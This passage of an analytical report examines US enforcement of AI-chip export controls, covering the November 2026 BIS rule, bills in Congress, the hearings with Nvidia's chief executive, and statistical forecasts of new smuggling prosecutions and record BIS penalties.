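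If the Houston timing was deliberate, the reason is also unclear. Officials might have wanted to look tough on smuggling on the day Trump approved sales. A simpler explanation is that prosecutors often announce a case soon after arrests, and agents had arrested Yuan and Gong in the previous ten days. The timing did not help the prosecution, since the defence later used the H200 decision in its dispute over White House records.

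### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

Politics had a more visible effect on the rule that BIS released on 15 November 2026. According to BIS, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, ordered and wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

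The rule appeared six days after the government extended the pause on the Affiliates Rule, so the administration kept one concession to China while tightening a different control. It also came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of smuggling allegations. Morrison Foerster cites worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense congressional oversight as background to the rule.

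The Megaspeed scandal cannot explain the whole rule. BIS already intended to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and carry out other export-control plans by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier. Pressure over Megaspeed may have made the rule stricter or brought it forward, but part of it was already overdue.

### What the new rule makes illegal

A new export rule applies only to later conduct, so it cannot help prosecutors with the six existing cases, though it can make future ones much easier to prove.

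At the time of Lui's alleged order in January 2024, for example, a shipment of servers from Los Angeles to a genuine Malaysian customer needed no licence, so prosecutors have to prove that the servers were meant for China. Today, sending the same servers to the same buyer without a licence would normally be illegal as soon as the shipment left the United States. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the exporter knew it was illegal, but they would not need to trace the servers to China.

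The same applies to shipments to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries and Malaysia have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Agents can also stop more shipments at the port, because a missing licence is easier to spot than a false customer.

Smugglers may adapt by lying about who owns the buyer. The exemption for US-headquartered companies also covers their foreign subsidiaries, provided the exporter files monthly reports. Several of the alleged schemes already used small US companies, and a smuggler could set up a Malaysian subsidiary of one and claim the exemption. The monthly reports would at least give investigators written statements to check, and a false statement could lead to a further charge.

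Smugglers could also ship through countries outside the five listed, such as Japan and Taiwan. Taiwanese prosecutors say eight servers in their case reached China through Japan. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials. The government also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule controls remote access to chips that may never go to China. Its threshold for "significant" computing power is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, counting linked data centres together. A data centre operator may also need a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers on that scale after the chips arrive, even if the original export was legal.

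Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites are exempt. Any prosecution under this part of the rule would differ from the six existing cases because the evidence would concern who used the chips rather than where someone shipped them.

The rule also includes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal. BIS could try to fine companies over those arrangements. A criminal case would be harder, because a company that relied on a reasonable reading of unclear rules probably did not break them wilfully.

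### Chinese companies abroad and in the United States

In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to send AI chips to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore cannot receive the chips without a licence, even if they stay in Malaysia. Some exporters may have thought that older restrictions ended when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

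The reminder could help prosecutors show that a defendant knew the law, though it did not create a new offence. An exporter who sold chips to such a subsidiary in June 2026 would find it hard to claim that the requirement seemed to have lapsed. One who did so in late 2025 would have a better argument because, according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts of the earlier guidance still applied.

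None of this covers chips that a Chinese company buys and uses inside the United States. BIS controls exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and a sale from one US address to another is none of these. A Chinese-owned company in California can therefore install B200s in a local data centre without an export licence, and its parent in China can use them over the internet. The November rule does not close this gap because its remote-access controls apply to data centres overseas.

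The gap also makes smuggling easier to start. A front company can buy chips from a US seller without needing a licence, and the export comes later. The seller can be liable if it knows about the planned export, but it has usually committed no crime if it believes the buyer's story.

### Companies that report themselves

The Justice Department's 2026 policy on corporate self-disclosure applies across the department, including to export cases. A company that reports its own violations may avoid prosecution, which *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) describes as a possible safe harbour.

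Prosecutors declined to charge Bosch, citing its disclosure and its "cooperation and timely remediation", according to Miller & Chevalier. Bosch still had to give up its profit and settle with BIS. The policy can therefore reduce the number of criminal cases against companies without reducing the number of civil fines.

The policy will probably have little effect on AI-chip cases, because the defendants are mostly individuals who allegedly hid what they were doing, and such people seldom report themselves. The policy could be more useful if it persuades a server manufacturer to report a dishonest employee or customer, because prosecutors could then use the company's records against the smugglers.

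### Bills before Congress

Three bills on chips and chipmaking machines were close to passing in early December 2026. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so a proposal added to it has a better chance of passing than it would alone.

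The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Five days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the House text included all three bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

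| Proposal | What it would do | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported AI chips are | In the House defence bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review AI-chip sales to China, much as it reviews arms sales | In the House defence bill, not yet law |
| Match Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking machines and press allies to adopt similar ones | In the House defence bill, not yet law |
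| Higher fines | Raise the maximum civil penalty | Not known to have passed |
| Whistleblower rewards | Pay people who report violations | Not known to have passed |
| Ten-year limitation period | Double the time in which prosecutors can bring charges | Not known to have passed |

The Chip Security Act would probably have the largest effect on smuggling cases. It would require a way to verify the location of chips, which dummy servers could not provide even if they fooled an inspector who counts boxes. As introduced in 2025, the bill would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted their chips. BIS could then penalise a large manufacturer for failing to report a diversion, without proving that it took part in the smuggling.

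The AI Overwatch Act would limit the president's freedom to approve sales. It might make H200s harder to buy legally in China, which could increase demand for smuggled ones.

The other three proposals are less advanced. In February, David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, welcomed work with Congress on stronger penalties, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. CSIS wrote in September that pending legislation could raise fines.

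Rewards could persuade insiders to come forward before they face charges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. At those rates, someone who exposed the Applied Materials violations could have received between $25 million and $76 million. Someone who exposed a front company with no assets might receive nothing, unless the law also gave whistleblowers a share of forfeited chips.

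A ten-year limit would give investigators more time to obtain records from abroad. Congress adopted one for sanctions violations in 2024 but left the limit under ECRA at five years. The Constitution prevents Congress from reviving a charge after its deadline has passed, but Congress can generally extend a deadline that is still running. The deadline for charging the earliest AI-chip offences is October 2027. If Congress acted before then, it could give prosecutors ten years to charge every AI-chip offence since the controls began.

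### Nvidia's chief executive and his critics

By December 2026 the argument over enforcement had become one about Nvidia's links to the White House. According to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), Huang had returned as chief executive at Trump's urging. On 1 December members of two House committees questioned him in private for about 12 hours, and two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

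In the House interview, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count (PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026)). That is about one such answer per page of the transcript, which is more than 250 pages long. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to the military uses of Nvidia's chips.

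That phrase is close to the legal test in the export rules, where "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if someone deliberately avoided the facts. To fine Nvidia over Megaspeed, BIS would need evidence that the company ignored specific warnings about where the chips were going, and Huang's poor memory doesn't show that.

Huang's account changed slightly during the week. He told the House that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he used the past tense, saying he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips. He promised that Nvidia would keep investigating, and said he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would send them to China.

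Nvidia now has a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and a technology called Fleet Intelligence meant to help detect smuggling. Huang argues that no company can stop smuggling alone and that the government must share the work. He also defends legal sales to China within national-security limits, saying that shutting out US suppliers could help Huawei grow.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for selling American AI technology to allies and for stronger enforcement against diversion. Peters told Congress that companies should "follow the law or be prepared for the consequences".

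Critics doubt that the administration can do both. In July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, used a statutory power to demand information about what she called a failure to enforce the chip controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). At the December hearing she accused Huang of putting profit before national security and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Scott directed his criticism at companies, but he also wanted the door to China "slammed shut".

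The critics have good evidence that the White House helped Huang keep his job. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called him twice while he was out of office and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. Gregory Meeks, a House Democrat, said Huang had also received White House guidance about his testimony and had revealed that the administration asked Nvidia to donate to the White House ballroom.

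These contacts create an obvious conflict of interest, but they do not show that anyone interfered with a smuggling investigation. Five days after the Senate hearing, prosecutors announced charges against Shao over servers for Megaspeed and its customers. Those charges are hard to reconcile with a general effort to protect Nvidia from embarrassment, but they are weaker evidence of how the government would treat Nvidia itself, because they do not accuse the company.

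The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. His department includes BIS, so senators can ask him about licences, civil fines and the suspended rule. The Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges, and Lutnick may know little about the cases it has turned down.

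## The odds of more charges and of a new record penalty

There is a little over a 60 percent chance that prosecutors will announce at least one new AI-chip case between early December 2026 and early March 2027. There is about a 15 percent chance that BIS will set a new record for a stand-alone penalty over the next year. Both estimates rely on very few past events.

### A new case within three months

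If cases arrive independently at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−r × t)

Five cases followed the first one in the 16 months to early December 2026, a rate of 3.75 a year. Over three months, a quarter of a year, that rate predicts 0.94 cases on average. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − e^(−0.94), or about 61 percent. Counting from other dates gives different answers:

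| Period used for the rate | Cases per year | Chance of a new case in 3 months | Chance in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first case, August 2025 | 4.5 | 68% | 99% |
| From the first case, but not counting it | 3.75 | 61% | 98% |
| From January 2025 | 3.1 | 54% | 96% |
| From October 2022 | 1.4 | 30% | 76% |

The 61 percent figure is the most defensible, because it reflects recent enforcement without counting the case that opened the window.

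The 95 percent interval for the rate, 1.2 to 8.8 cases a year, implies a 26 to 89 percent chance of at least one case in the next three months. A forecaster who needs a single number can average over all the rates that might have produced five cases in 16 months. The chance of no case in the next three months is then (16/19)ⁿ, where n is between 5 and 6 depending on what the forecaster assumed about the rate beforehand. That gives a 58 to 64 percent chance of at least one case, so averaging over the possible rates hardly changes the answer.

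As a rough check, about 69 percent of all the 91-day stretches between the first announcement and 8 December 2026 contain a later new case. Most of the empty stretches fall in the long gap between March and October 2026. The stretches overlap heavily, so this is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate periods would be.

Averaging over the possible rates gives about a 95 percent chance of at least one new case in a full year, and about an 84 percent chance of one to seven.

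### Reasons to adjust the estimate

Sealed cases should not raise the estimate much. The rate is based on announcements, so it already includes the usual number of cases that courts unseal after arrests. A higher estimate is justified only if there is reason to think that more cases than usual are under seal.

Larger budgets matter little over three months, because new agents need time to build cases. In February 2026, David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, told Congress in written testimony to "expect more criminal and civil enforcement". Prosecutors have announced three new AI-chip cases since then, a rate of about 3.8 a year, compared with about 3.6 a year between the first case and his testimony. The pace has hardly changed, although a modest increase would be impossible to see in so few cases.

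Cooperating defendants are a better reason for a higher estimate. Hsu and Sun have both agreed to help prosecutors and may know of other suppliers or brokers. There is also at least one reported investigation. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) links to the network's report that the Justice Department is investigating Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. That investigation may end without charges, or prosecutors might add her to the New York case, as they did with Shao, which would not count as a new case.

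Cases bunch together, which is a reason to lower the forecast. Prosecutors announced the New York and Atlanta cases six days apart, and two cases in one week don't raise the chance of a case in a later quarter. Counting that pair as one event leaves four events in 16 months, or three a year, and lowers the chance of a new case within three months to 53 percent. These adjustments roughly cancel out, so the forecast stays close to where it started.

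### How the wording changes the answer

Lui's case shows that a forecast about new charges can depend on whether it counts cases when they are filed or when they are announced. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and he was arrested on 1 October. Prosecutors therefore filed a new AI-chip case in the third quarter of 2026, but no new case became public that quarter.

The gap was longer in Houston, where Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 but the Justice Department did not announce the case until 8 December. Anyone who settled a question about October filings at the end of that month would have answered no and learned 38 days later that this was wrong. A question based on filing dates therefore needs a waiting period before anyone settles it, and some cases may still be sealed even then.

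Defendants added to an existing case raise a different counting problem. The Justice Department announced the charges against Shao under the number of the New York case, 26 Cr. 100. They count if the question is about new defendants or new indictments, but not if it is about new cases. Defining a case by its court number would settle this dispute but create another over Houston, where prosecutors filed separate complaints against Gong and Yuan.

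The table applies the same method to four possible wordings. It counts events after the first case, up to 8 December 2026.

| What must happen | Past events | Rate per year | Chance in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors announce a new case or add a defendant to an old one | 6 | 4.5 | 68% |
| Prosecutors announce a new case | 5 | 3.75 | 61% |
| Prosecutors announce a new case that began with an indictment | 3 | 2.25 | 43% |
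| Prosecutors announce charges against a company | 1 | 0.75 | 17% |

Only the Tampa, New York and second Los Angeles cases began with an indictment. The chance of any indictment in a chip case would be higher than 43 percent, since that would also include indictments that follow a complaint. In Atlanta, for example, prosecutors will normally need an indictment unless the defendants waive it or the case ends early.

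The estimate for companies is the least reliable because it depends on Hao Global alone. News coverage can also suggest that prosecutors have charged a company when they have charged only its staff. In the New York case, Supermicro stresses in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant. Official summaries can also be imprecise. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the March indictment as one of "three Super Micro executives", although Sun was an outside broker.

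### What a record penalty would require

The record stand-alone penalty is Seagate's $300 million. For each violation, BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Beating the record would therefore take more than $150 million of illegal transactions or, if the transactions were small, at least 802 violations. That is almost twice the 429 in Seagate's case, so a new record is much more likely to come from large sales than from many small ones.

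BIS rarely goes to the limit. Mondaq calls the maximum fine for Applied Materials uncommon and notes that most settlements are for less. The sales needed for a record therefore depend on how severely BIS treats the company:

| If BIS fined a company at the same rate as | Fine as share of sales | Illegal sales needed to pass $300 million | Fine on $510 million of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 200% | $150 million | $1.02 billion |
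| Bosch | 50% | $600 million | $255 million |
| Seagate | 27% | $1.1 billion | $139 million |

The last column uses the value of the servers that the defendants in the New York case allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025. BIS could legally impose a penalty of just over $1 billion for those servers, but a penalty at the rates it applied to Bosch or Seagate would not set a record.

If prosecutors' figures are right, three of the six criminal cases (Houston, New York and the second Los Angeles case) involve more than $150 million of controlled goods, so the legal ceiling is not the main obstacle to a record penalty. BIS also needs a party that it can charge and that can pay, and small firms such as Hao Global and Earthmade Computer are unlikely to have $300 million. Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the New York case, may have more money, but BIS would have to collect it from abroad.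 BIS could best press the buyer by threatening its access to US goods, the same kind of pressure that persuaded ZTE to pay.

Super Micro could afford a large fine, but prosecutors describe it as a target of the deception. BIS might still argue that the company is responsible for what Liaw knew, since he was a senior executive and board member. The Cadence case offers some precedent. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* says that case centered on local employees who rerouted sales through front companies. BIS also relied on more than what Cadence actually knew. According to Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, the settlement depended on what the company had "reason to know", including what it was aware was highly probable. But the comparison is limited because Cadence pleaded guilty to a crime, while Super Micro says it is not a defendant.

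In 2006, Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran and paid a $150,000 criminal fine, according to Fortune (2026). It paid BIS another $125,400 to settle 12 charges. A company's record can raise its fine under BIS's guidelines, but a case from 20 years ago may have little effect.

A BIS fine over the New York servers would probably take more than a year. BIS fined Seagate about 19 months after its last violation, Bosch after 21 months and Applied Materials after 43. The alleged New York scheme ended in December 2025, so similar delays would put a fine between July 2027 and July 2029.

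TSMC's case could produce a record penalty sooner because BIS appears to have started investigating the company earlier. The maximum penalty is reportedly $1 billion or more. If it is $1 billion, BIS would have to impose about 30 percent of it to exceed Seagate's penalty. In Bosch's case, BIS imposed about a quarter of the maximum.

### Why the average fine misleads

The ten fines that BIS imposed in fiscal 2025 and the six known settlements from the first half of 2026 total about $402 million, an average of $25 million. Thirteen of the fines were below $5 million, and the other three were $36 million or more. The median was about $1.5 million.

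Coastal PVA Technology's suspended penalty of $1.7 million is closer to a typical fine. It covered 18 illegal sales averaging about $22,000 each, according to figures in KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). Applied Materials' fine was about 150 times as large as Coastal's penalty.

One more fine of $300 million would raise the average fine from $25 million to $41 million without changing what most companies pay. The average is therefore a poor guide to the size of the next fine. It is also a poor guide to the chance of a new record, because it does not show how often very large fines occur.

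The same problem affects claims about the value of enforcement. Peters told Congress that BIS "generates far more in fines, forfeiture, and restitution than it costs". For fiscal 2025, he compared about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution with $87 million of enforcement funding. But Cadence and John Walker, the defendant in the helicopter-parts fraud, account for about $244 million of that $278 million. Everything else came to roughly $35 million, less than half of the funding. Enforcement could easily look like a loss in a year without a very large case, even if agents did the same work.

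### The yearly chance of a record

BIS has imposed one stand-alone record penalty, on Seagate in April 2023, since its current statute, ECRA, became law in August 2018. One record in 8.3 years is a rate of 0.12 a year, which gives about an 11 percent chance of a new one in the next 12 months. Because this estimate rests on a single event, its 95 percent interval is wide, from less than 1 percent to 49 percent.

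Another way to estimate the chance does not require a rate. If every year's largest fine came from the same distribution, each year would be equally likely to have the highest one. The chance that the largest fine in 2027 exceeds every fine from the eight years 2019 to 2026 would then be 1 in 9, also about 11 percent.

Both methods assume that fines are not getting larger, but there are signs that they are. Hughes Hubbard called Cadence's $95 million BIS fine the largest stand-alone corporate penalty in more than two years, and less than seven months later BIS fined Applied Materials $252.5 million. In 2024, BIS also removed the low caps on fines for less serious violations. In October 2025, Carlson compared the change in export penalties to a move from peanuts to elephants, although Cadence was then the main recent example.

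A forecaster can give more weight to this recent period. In the 44 months since Seagate's fine, BIS has imposed two stand-alone fines of more than $90 million, a rate of 0.55 a year. Counting Seagate's, one of the three fines that large reached $300 million. If a third of future ones do too, record fines would come at a rate of 0.18 a year, which gives about a 17 percent chance of one in any given year.

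Including ZTE's 2017 and 2018 settlements as separate penalties would raise the figure further, to a 26 percent chance of another fine of $300 million or more in a year. On that count, BIS imposed three penalties that large between January 2017 and December 2026. But ZTE's second penalty came from breaking its first settlement, so the two are not independent, and BIS doesn't treat either as a stand-alone penalty.

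A reasonable estimate for the next year is about 15 percent, though anything from 5 to 30 percent is hard to rule out. For the next three months, the chance is about 4 percent.

Companies often settle with BIS and the Justice Department on the same day, and headlines may give the combined sum. Cadence's combined penalties came to more than $140 million, of which BIS imposed $95 million. To avoid ambiguity, a forecasting question should specify a BIS civil penalty, set the threshold in dollars and state whether suspended amounts count.

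### Published forecasts

No public forecasting question appears to cover the number of AI-chip prosecutions or a record BIS fine. The closest ones are about smuggling itself, new rules and Nvidia's chief executive.

In *Will controlled AI chips be smuggled into China* (2024), users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated the chance that smugglers would take controlled AI chips into China through each of 12 countries before 2026. In July 2025, their forecasts were 86 percent for Singapore, 72 percent for Taiwan, 60 percent for Malaysia and 59 percent for Thailand. By October, Metaculus had resolved the Singapore question as yes. The Singapore forecast was good, but one result isn't enough to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

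The figures for Malaysia and Thailand look low in hindsight. In November 2025, prosecutors alleged that the Tampa defendants had sent 400 chips to China through those two countries. But an allegation may not settle a question about whether smuggling took place.

An older Metaculus question, by Lawrence (2023), covered exports of controlled chips to China before 2024, 2026 and 2032. The site annulled all three parts in March 2025, so they can't show how accurate the forecasts were. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered new rules in 2025. New rules are a poor proxy for prosecutions because charges rose while rule-making slowed.

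People betting on the Megaspeed affair wagered on Jensen Huang's job, trading more than $11 million in three related contracts on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%*). Hours before he returned as Nvidia's chief executive, the contracts implied an 11 percent chance that he would. Events with that probability should happen about one time in nine, so his return does not prove the price was wrong.

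*AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British think tank BISI, calls similar federal cases "very likely" within 12 months. This is a safe prediction because even the lowest rate in the first table gives a 76 percent chance of a new case in a year. A forecast of the number of cases, or of a case in a particular three months, would be a better test.
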